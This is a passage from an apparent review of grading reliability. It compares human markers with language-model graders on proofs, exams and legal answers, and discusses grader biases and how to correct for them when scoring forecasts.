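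Generalizability theory divides the variation in grades among its sources. In the simplest case, where every grader marks every answer, the dependability of the average of *n* graders' grades is

Φ = σ²(answers) / [σ²(answers) + (σ²(graders) + σ²(rest)) / *n*].

If the variances are 0.04 for answers, 0.01 for graders' severity and 0.01 for everything else, one grader's marks have a dependability of 0.67. Averaging two graders' marks raises it to 0.80, and averaging four graders' marks raises it to 0.89.

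The method can measure a source of variation only if the study varies it. Running a model grader twice with the same prompt measures only the randomness of its output. In a pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a model gave each of 20 answers the same score on both runs, so its measured reliability would be 1.000 even if its grades were bad. Zhu proposes varying the wording of the instructions instead, though three wordings are too few for a precise result. In simulations of a grader with no randomness, Φ averaged 0.865 but ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 in the middle 90% of studies.

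### How far trained markers differ

The evidence on trained human graders comes from essays and exams, not forecasts. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the grading of open-text legal answers. In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was .58, and that of the panel's average was .96. The second figure doesn't mean that the professors agreed. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders, each with reliability ρ, as

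*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

which is .96 for 17 graders at .58.

In a German study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 mock-exam scripts on an 18-point scale. They had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. That gap grows with the number of markers. If grades follow a normal distribution, two markers would typically differ by about two points.

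In school exams, agreement between graders depends heavily on the subject. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marks in *Marking consistency metrics*, mostly from answers with pre-agreed marks that exam boards in England slip unannounced into markers' work. They estimated the chance that a candidate gets the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would produce. It was 0.96 for a mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of getting that grade or a neighbouring one was above 0.95 in every qualification.

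Two markers grade each Estonian school-leaving essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.5% of essays needed a third marker in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Of the 96 appeals in 2024, 60% raised the score, but students usually appeal for a reason, so this is not the error rate for all essays.

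**Rubrics and training.** According to Nagl, rubrics raise agreement most when they are specific to the task, divide the answer into criteria, and come with examples or training. In a German public-law mock exam, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a points scheme and 2.94 with one. Some markers are still harsher than others, and one study of law marking found that shared criteria made markers consistent only when they also compared their marking.

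Graders agree more on yes/no criteria than on finer scales, but Nagl warns that this is partly because yes/no criteria discard information. Replacing partial credit with pass or fail may therefore raise a test's agreement figures without improving the grading.

JudgmentBench found that comparing answers in pairs recovered their intended quality order much better than scoring them with rubrics. Practising attorneys assessed legal answers written at three quality levels. Their pairwise rankings correlated with the intended order at .91, and their rubric scores at .15. Nagl points out that the researchers had created the levels by prompting a model, so all aspects of quality rose and fell together, and that nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers. However, in *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, summarises a study of real exam answers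 in which marking and comparison produced very similar rankings.

**Double marking.** Early studies found large gains from averaging two markers' grades. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four teachers marked 290 biology scripts. Single teachers' marks had an average correlation of 0.64 with each other, while averages of two teachers' marks had an average correlation of 0.84. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts only 0.78 for averages of two, and the extra 0.06 may have come from comparing pairs that shared a teacher. Another study found that adding a second marker produced most of the gain, and that a third and fourth added less.

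Modern exams gain much less from double marking. An analysis of 512,224 marks from English exams found only small improvements. In a 2005 study, averaging random pairs of examiners brought the marks significantly closer to a senior examiner's for at most a quarter of the examiners. Ofqual suggests that changes to the exams since the 1980s may explain the difference, and expects better questions and mark schemes to improve reliability more than a second marker would. If modern mark schemes have already made single marking reliable, averaging can add little. By the formula, averaging two marks would raise a reliability of 0.64 by 0.14, but a reliability of 0.95 by only 0.02.

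### Reliability depends on the answers too

Reliability coefficients measure how large grading errors are compared with the differences between answers. In the dependability example, one grader's marks had a dependability of 0.67. If the same grader marked answers that were more alike, with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.04, dependability would fall to 0.33, though the grading would be no worse.

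Zhu shows how badly this can mislead. He built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own ten-item checklist, and knew which items each answer contained because he had put them there. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked every item and returned readable verdicts for 180 answers. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a classical coefficient for yes/no items:

KR-20 = [*K* / (*K* − 1)] × [1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) / *s*²],

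where *K* is the number of items, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers credited with item *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. It measures whether answers that earn one item tend to earn the others.

The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a grader that never erred would have looked about as unreliable as the model. In simulations with the model's error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A grader that was wrong 20% of the time could get the same coefficient as one that was wrong 10% of the time if the answers it graded varied more in quality.

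Two other classical statistics were also too low for the error-free verdicts. At pass marks from four to seven items, a dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and an estimate of classification accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85. The model's own pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time.

The error rates are more informative. The model accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, so its mistakes nearly always raised the score. Weak answers gained the most. At those rates, an answer with none of the ten items would score about 1.0 on average, one with five would score 5.5, and one with all ten would gain nothing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the rubric's author can start by rewriting those five. A grader also needs the false-accept and false-reject rates to correct scores for mistaken matches.

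Measuring a grader's error rates requires correct verdicts for at least a sample of answers, and the estimates can be rough. Zhu's 95% interval for the false-accept rate runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, because the readable answers came from only 13 questions. The answers were also artificially easy to check, because the same sentences were repeated word for word. Counting the unreadable verdicts as errors would raise the overall error rate to 18.3%. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on these estimates. It follows from the formula, which doesn't separate the grader's errors from differences between the answers.

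### The human ceiling

If experts disagree, no grader can match all of them, but a grader can agree with one expert more closely than two experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert's grade is the right grade plus an independent error, and two experts' grades correlate at ρ. A flawless grader's grades would then correlate with a single expert's at √ρ, which is higher than ρ. The table uses ρ = .63, the reliability of a single reviewer in a study of German case solutions that Nagl cites.

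| Compared with | Another expert | Flawless grader |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of three experts | 0.73 | 0.91 |

A model grader in that study reached .76 against the average of three reviewers. The fair comparison is with .73, the figure for one more reviewer against that average, so the model did about as well as another reviewer would. Comparing it with .63 makes the model look better than human. Nagl finds that published comparisons rarely measure models and humans in the same way.

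The error can also count against the model. Karjus and colleagues compared how much models' scores differed from the average of two human scores with how much the two humans' own scores differed from it. But each human's score makes up half of that average. If human errors are independent and equally large, a third human's score would typically be √3, or about 1.7, times as far from the average as the original two, so a model could match a human marker and still look worse.

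A fairer method is the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead calls a grader human-like if its average kappa with human annotators is within one standard deviation of the human mean, 0.801. That threshold doesn't transfer to another set of answers, because kappa changes with the share of answers that are right.

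All of these calculations assume that one grade is correct, but for judgments several may be legitimate. Rhead and colleagues note that their figures would be somewhat higher if exam boards recorded every legitimate mark instead of one. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners split on a point that the grading rules did not cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

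Averaging can't resolve that kind of split. In 1967, a critic of multiple marking objected that it was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". A 1969 reply showed that the objection holds only when examiners are each highly consistent but strongly disagree with one another. If half the experts would give an answer 1 and half would give it 0, each for good reasons, a grader who gives 0.5 matches their average but agrees with none of them. For such cases, Nagl recommends checking graders against a set of acceptable grades, and cites a study in which model graders chosen for how well they matched forced single labels performed up to 31% worse.

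## How well language models award partial credit

The best evidence on how well language models award partial credit comes from grading mathematical proofs and exam answers. Examiners have long given partial credit for such work, so researchers can compare a model's marks with those of qualified people. Most forecasting tests grade answers as right or wrong, so they provide few partial marks for comparison.

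Some of this evidence also applies to grading forecasts. In both settings, the grader compares a text with a reference answer and scores how much of it is right. Giving too much credit to half-right answers or using a rubric with gaps would therefore distort the scores in similar ways. The error rates are less applicable, because checking a proof means following an argument line by line, while grading a forecast usually means comparing it with what happened. Exams also reward good reasoning that ends in a wrong result, and candidates don't attach probabilities to their answers. The error rates below are therefore probably too high for forecasts that name a person or a place, and more relevant to long written ones.

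At least one benchmark, *SciPredict* by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, already uses a model grader and rubrics on free-text predictions. Its 405 questions ask for the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, taken from studies that appeared after March 2025. Some questions are multiple-choice, some ask for a number, and the rest ask for a prediction in the forecaster's own words, which a language model grades against one to ten rubrics written by experts. Across all formats, frontier models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. These figures don't show how accurate the grader is, and a lenient grader would raise every model's free-text results. Spicer's test on Asimov's predictions did check a model's grades against human ones, but on only ten predictions.

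### University proofs

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five language models attempt 272 university-level proof problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Where possible, two experts were assigned to each problem, and a third settled disagreements. A complete proof earned 1, and one with a small omission earned 0.9. A single contained error lowered the grade to 0.75, and an error that spread to other parts of the proof lowered it to 0.5. Seven language models then graded the same proofs using rubrics the experts had refined.

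The experts' average grade was 0.795. GPT-5.2 Pro's average was the closest to it, at 0.830, and Llama 4 Maverick's was the highest, at 0.901. In the next table, a grade of 0.9 or more is a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and the ones they failed count as flawed. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Wrong verdicts |
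|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | about 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | about 26% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes offset each other. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts failed and failed about 8 that the experts passed.

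The graders were too lenient in some subjects and too harsh in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.36 more than the experts on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4 gave 0.15 less, perhaps because models deduct credit for skipped routine steps, which experts accept. Subtracting the same correction for leniency from every grade would push grades that are already too low even lower.

Lenient graders have often noticed the flaw. When Gonzalez and colleagues let the graders write a critique, the critiques frequently identified substantial mathematical flaws, but the graders still awarded a pass or an overly generous grade. Asking for a plain pass or fail did not remove the leniency either. At least part of the problem is therefore deciding how much a known flaw should lower the grade.

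Even modest leniency can change which answer a forecaster should give. In the earlier example of the next prime minister, the favourite had a 44% chance of getting the job if the ruling party kept it, so a credit of 0.4 for naming only the party was just low enough to make naming the favourite the better choice. If a grader inflates that credit by 0.035, GPT-5.2 Pro's average excess on proofs, naming the favourite is still better. If it inflates the credit by 0.106, Llama 4 Maverick's average, the forecaster does better to name only the party, even though the rubric set the right incentive.

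### Students' solutions and models' solutions

The proofs in that study all came from language models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared grading on human and model work. It used transcriptions of 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems, and another 224 solutions that language models wrote in the style of students. Human experts marked both sets step by step. Four model graders received the problem, a reference solution and a points scheme, and had to reason before giving a mark.

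To provide a human baseline, a second marker re-graded 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first marks. The two markers agreed exactly on 82% of these answers and never differed by two points or more. Every model grader matched the experts on less than 38% of the students' answers.

| Grader | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2+ points, students | Off by 2+ points, models |
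|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for an error. Typically, a student had miscalculated, and Gemini gave credit for later steps that earned none under the points scheme. In another 20, Gemini missed a gap in the logic or did not penalize it. The other 18 involved non-standard layout and skipped steps.

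All four graders did better on the model-written solutions. Mao and colleagues think this is because models make similar mistakes, while students' mistakes are more varied and less predictable to a language model. Rewriting the text in a different style did not close the gap. Their explanation is plausible, but another factor, such as how clearly a solution sets out its steps, could affect both how predictable it is and how easy it is to grade.

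Evidence from legal exams gives a reason to doubt the obvious reading, which would be encouraging for a forecasting test because models will write most of the answers.

### Legal exams

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) is the Thai study in which no model reproduced the minority examiner's reading. Three certified examiners and 26 language models each gave 15 mock-exam answers a mark out of 10. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's text.

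On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as the three leading models did. The examiners disagreed on the third, most widely over one answer, which they scored 1, 7 and 8. That answer reached the right conclusions but cited only the general rule about changes of company directors and left out the good-faith exception, which is decisive in the reference answer. Under the grading rules, a right conclusion earns 0 to 1 with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning. The rules don't specify which range applies when the decisive provision is missing.

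Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave this answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and all three noted the missing provision. Their grades are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, a grade no examiner would have given. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 models as siding with the majority, but their threshold was an average of 5 over the three most disputed answers, so the count includes some models whose grades fell between those of the majority and the minority.

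Two smaller models failed in ways that would matter in any test with partial credit. GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave a high mark because the conclusion was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, which reduced a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps to pass or fail. Its written comments were coherent, so someone reading them would not have noticed the problem.

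The oldest grader, GPT-4o, inflated scores the most. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models write a judgment for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. The official committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o, using criteria drawn from the official ones and a correct legal analysis, gave them 88, 90 and 85.

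The committee and GPT-4o nearly agreed about language. They differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave all three judgments 0 and GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30. The committee admitted that the texts looked convincing at first glance. The study covers only three judgments and uses a grader that is now well out of date, so it is weak evidence of how lenient current models are. It does show that leniency can hide differences in quality, since the spread in scores was 29 points under the committee but only 5 under GPT-4o, which did not rank the best judgment first.

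### A near-zero average gap

Model graders aren't always generous on average. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini as a grader on 45 solutions to 15 German law cases. (This is the study whose model grader reached a correlation of .76 with the average of three reviewers.) For each case, one solution came from a person working alone, one from a person with AI help and one from a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing its origin, and the author of the case also graded it. The model graded each solution on ten criteria worth 100 points in total.

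On average, the model's marks were 0.01 points below the reviewers'. On a typical solution, though, they were 10.8 points away. Both figures can be true because overpayments and underpayments cancel in the first and add up in the second. If *e* is the model's mark minus the human one, then

average of *e*² = (average of *e*)² + variance of *e*,

and a near-zero average gap removes only the first term on the right. A grader that gave every solution the same mark, the human average, would have no average gap at all.

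Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) report similar figures in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. They compared five model graders with native speakers on 302 answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with one person grading each answer. GPT-5.4's average signed gap from the human grades was −1.12%, but its grade for an answer typically differed from the human grade by 10.21 percentage points.

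The model's distance of about ten points may be no worse than a person's. In the German study, the highest and lowest of the three reviewers' marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. If their marks follow a normal distribution around the right one, a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the average of the three, slightly further than the model. A single mark on these cases is therefore unreliable, whether it comes from a person or the model.

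Random errors in individual grades matter less when averaged over a large test. With an error of 10.8 points per solution, the average over 100 solutions would typically be off by about one point. But this assumes that the errors don't depend on who wrote the answer. If a grader gives one forecaster 10 points too many and another 10 too few, its errors average to zero, but its comparison of the two is off by 20 points, however many answers it grades.

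Nagl and colleagues found signs that how well a model grades depends on whether a person or a model wrote the solution. In one test, they counted how many of the five reviewers the model equalled or beat in closeness to the case author's mark. GPT-5.4-mini equalled or beat three reviewers on solutions written by people, which is enough to pass, but none on solutions written by models. In their tests of whether a model could replace a reviewer, all six model graders did worse on model-written solutions.

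Mao and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. The German result rests on 15 model-written solutions and five reviewers, and Nagl and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the primary grader's success rate. The mathematical evidence is stronger because it covers many more answers, but the subjects and the human standards differ, so neither result is a safe guide to forecasts. Anyone using a model grader on AI-written forecasts should check it on a sample of those forecasts and report the gap separately for each system.

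### One overall mark or many yes/no criteria

A grader can read an answer and give it one mark, or check it against a list of yes/no criteria and add up the points. The studies above differ in too many other ways to show which method is more accurate, but we can use arithmetic to work out what a list can and can't do.

Suppose all criteria count equally and an answer meets a share *t* of them. If the grader accepts unmet criteria at a rate *a* and rejects met ones at a rate *b*, the expected grade is

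*t* + *a*(1 − *t*) − *bt*.

The middle term is leniency, which helps weak answers most, as in Zhu's checklist experiment. With *a* = 10% and *b* = 0, an answer that meets half its criteria gains 0.05. If there are ten criteria and mistakes are independent, the grade varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.07. Increasing the list to forty criteria reduces the standard deviation to 0.03 but doesn't change the 0.05 gain.

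In experiments with lists of criteria, some models also graded more generously than others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two models check reports by three AI research systems against 931 yes/no criteria written by experts. The models agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but OpenAI's reports scored 0.620 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them and 0.771 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Both graders ranked the three systems in the same order, so a test that uses one grader throughout may get the ranking right, but scores from different graders are not comparable.

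Abdoli and colleagues also used lists, with points for correct content and deductions for errors. Four of their five graders were lenient by 2.01% to 6.56% on average. Their design made that result more likely, because the experts wrote the deductions after reading each answer and listed only errors they found in it. On the deductions, a model could disagree with the expert only by missing an error, which raises the score.

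Adding up points also assumes that each part of an answer has a value independent of the others. Under the Thai grading rules, a right conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 and a wrong conclusion with good reasoning at most 4, but a right conclusion with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. Separate points for the conclusion and the reasoning would add up to at most 5, so the list would need an extra item for having both. The value of one claim in a forecast can likewise depend on another. If a forecaster predicts a coup and describes the general who will lead it, and there is no coup, a correct description of the general should earn little or nothing.

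The main advantage of a list of criteria is that its author can find which ones account for most of the grading errors, as Zhu did, whereas a single mark of 0.75 doesn't show where the grading went wrong.

### What changes the grades

Stricter rubric wording may have little effect on the grades a model gives. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the model graders a second rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67, and its typical error from 0.13 to 0.14. The researchers conclude that the model's own standard of correctness outweighs the instructions. This comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because the experts had graded only with the first rubric, so a model that followed the second one perfectly might have agreed with them less. The grades themselves are better evidence, because they barely changed.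 For example, the average grade for proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 0.883 to 0.866.

Rubrics probably help more when they settle specific cases in advance. The Thai examiners needed a rule for answers that reach the right conclusion but omit the decisive provision, and the graders in *RealMath-Eval* needed a firm rule for steps that follow a miscalculation. A rubric for forecasts might specify how much credit to give for naming the right party but the wrong person, and how many days late an event can happen and still count.

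Language models grade less accurately on finer scales. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on short science answers that people had already labelled. It chose the human label 76% of the time when there were two labels and 57% of the time when there were five. Some decline was inevitable, because more labels give a grader more ways to be wrong. But many of the model's mistakes involved partial credit. It often confused "correct" with "partially correct", and it frequently called irrelevant answers partially correct.

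**Reference answers.** A reference answer helps a lot in answer matching, where the grader only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. But it doesn't specify how much credit a partly right answer deserves. GPT-4o had a correct legal analysis in the Polish study, and the graders in *RealMath-Eval* had full solutions, but both still made large errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash to grade college chemistry answers on 27 yes/no criteria. Showing the model five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on human-graded answers reached 86.8%, which suggests that training a grader could work better than showing a model a few examples when thousands of graded answers are available.

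Asking the same model several times and combining the verdicts removes some randomness, but it doesn't correct a model that is consistently lenient. On 80 test conversations with a chatbot, Rao and Callison-Burch found that repetition raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each set-up only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. A panel of three different models scored 57.1%, compared with 60.4% for its best member alone, because the other two were weaker.

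**Abstention.** A grader can also withhold a grade. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and kept the grade only if enough of the runs agreed. The table compares their loosest and strictest settings. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy on answers that were graded under the loosest setting but withheld under the strictest.

| Labels | Share graded | Accuracy | Accuracy on withheld answers |
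|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.2% → 85.6% | 77.4% → 81.1% | about 52% |
| Five | 92.8% → 54.0% | 59.3% → 64.1% | about 53% |

The method worked well with two labels. The model did little better than a coin toss on the withheld answers, and people would have had to grade only about one answer in seven. With five labels, people would have had to grade nearly half the answers, and more than a third of the remaining grades would still have been wrong, since ten runs of one model can agree on a mistake.

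A grader that uses a list of criteria can abstain on some of them, so the test needs a rule for scoring those. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can skip such a criterion, count it as unmet or give it partial credit. If an answer meets six of ten criteria, fails two and leaves two undecided, its grade is 0.75 if the grader skips the undecided two, 0.60 if it counts them as unmet and 0.70 if it gives them half credit. For forecasts, the right choice depends on why the grader is unsure. If nobody has published the facts, skipping the criterion avoids penalizing the forecaster for something that cannot be settled. If the forecast is too vague to check, the criterion should count as unmet, because otherwise a forecaster could raise its grade by being vague wherever it expected to be wrong.

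## Biases of model graders and how to correct for them

Besides being lenient towards half-right answers, a model grader may give marks that depend on where an answer appears, how long it is or who wrote it. Researchers have measured most of these biases on chatbot answers rather than forecasts.

### Order of presentation

A model grader that compares two answers may favour one because it comes first or second. Researchers have known about this position bias since 2023, and they measure it by showing the grader each pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 graders this way in March and April 2026, using the test conversations in MT-Bench, and reports how far the first answer's win rate was from 0.5. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Among models released in 2026, it was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.083 for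 GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not hold for graders that reason before answering.

The share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed is a more useful figure than the gap, because a lean towards the first answer in some pairs can cancel a lean towards the second in others and leave only a small gap. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 had a gap of only 0.020 on MT-Bench but changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, a harder set in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. The share tends to rise with difficulty. In *Reliability without Validity*, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

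The same experiments show that a grader can be consistent and wrong, so getting the same verdicts from a grader twice does not show that they are correct. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when it graded the same pairs again, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. But it also had the largest position bias, and its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

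Ties may inflate some of these bias figures. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 0.057 but changed only 7.7% of its verdicts. Without ties, a gap that large would require the verdict to change on at least 11.4% of pairs.

Position bias doesn't arise when a grader checks one answer at a time against a reference. If a test compares forecasts in pairs, the usual remedy is to ask the grader in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five models from 2024 and 2025. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better and a tie is always a mistake.

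### Length and formatting

Two 2026 studies appear to contradict each other about whether graders favour longer answers. Soumik found a bias of up to +0.44, while *Reliability without Validity* found less than 0.011 for all 21 graders. Five models appear in both studies.

| Grader | Padded pairs (Soumik) | Real pairs (*Reliability without Validity*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
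| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things. Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The other study calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for real pairs of answers.

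Real answers also differ in accuracy and usefulness, so a grader that uses length only to break ties will do so constantly on padded pairs but seldom on real ones. If 5% of real pairs were otherwise tied, a bias of 0.44 among them would shift the overall balance by about two percentage points. The correlation is also hard to interpret. Longer answers are often more thorough, so even an unbiased grader could show a positive correlation, and a value near zero doesn't prove that a grader ignores length.

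*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* supports this explanation. It added a fixed, harmless string of padding to answers and found a bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. On real pairs, MiniMax M2.7's correlation was 0.0004.

For forecasts, a better test of a grader's length bias uses pairs of answers that say the same thing, with one padded to be longer, because two forecasters may make the same prediction at different lengths. Some models favour the longer version and others the shorter, so testers have to measure the bias of the grader they are using.

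Formatting biased four of Soumik's five graders more than length did, but had only a small effect on GPT-4o. When the content was the same, the bias towards headings and bullet points over plain prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step reduced its bias only to +0.60. Stripping the formatting before grading is simpler and removes the cause.

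### The grader's own text and author labels

A grader may also favour text that it wrote. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that chooses its own answer may be right.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models favour their own answers when quality is held constant. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two other models scored every answer out of 10. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with others that had scored within 0.25 points, judging each pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of these pairs. In pairs of other models' answers, it chose an arbitrarily designated one both times in 43.4%. The difference, +0.307, is its self-preference, the highest of the 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, meaning that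 it favoured other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others', and three showed no clear bias.

The baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It designates either answer in a pair equally often, so a preference for a particular style cancels out of the baseline and is not corrected for. A grader that likes the style it happens to write in will therefore still appear to favour itself. Whether the grader favours its own writing or only the style matters for explaining the bias, but a forecaster that writes like its grader benefits either way.

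Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference on work with no writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then graded all the selections without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other grader rated them highly too. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and grader severity, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks, average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual graders still varied considerably, so the low average does not show that any particular grader is unbiased.

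Naming the author had a much clearer effect than true authorship, which made no significant difference. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection "your own selection" instead of attributing it to "another language model", its score rose by 0.43 points, about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six of the ten graders both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. On research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the score for feasibility. A tester can avoid this bias by removing names and by not asking a model to grade a forecast in the same conversation where the model wrote it.

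Whether graders favour related models is less clear. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a grader, Gemma 4 31B, understated the accuracy of an older model from its own family, Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3's biology answers were 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the grader rated them 11.5 points less accurate. An unrelated grader, Mistral Large, made a similar mistake, so the cause was probably something about the answers.

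Yang and colleagues suggest asking a grader that must compare two whole answers to choose the better one separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This reduced graders' preference for their own answers by 31.5% on average.

### Biases that matter most for forecasts

Model graders can mark correct answers wrong when their reference answers are flawed. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a human fact-check of 400 of 998 answers to trivia questions from an existing dataset. It estimates that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked wrong were factually correct, because the references had left out valid answers or were out of date. Model graders that saw only these references made similar errors. The best of them gave correct answers 0.198 less than full credit on average, but gave wrong answers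 an average credit of only 0.027.

Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the rest against facts from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. It scored correct answers 0.082 too low on average, though it gave wrong answers 0.073. Plain matching did better on answers the dataset marked as correct. A forecasting question with one official answer therefore needs no extra evidence, but one such as "What will the central bank announce?" may have several true answers. Searching can also return an answer from a later date than the question asked about.

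*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives another reason to improve the evidence before changing the grader. On seven benchmarks, the information given to a grader mattered more than which of three graders was used, although the graders' prices differed at least tenfold.

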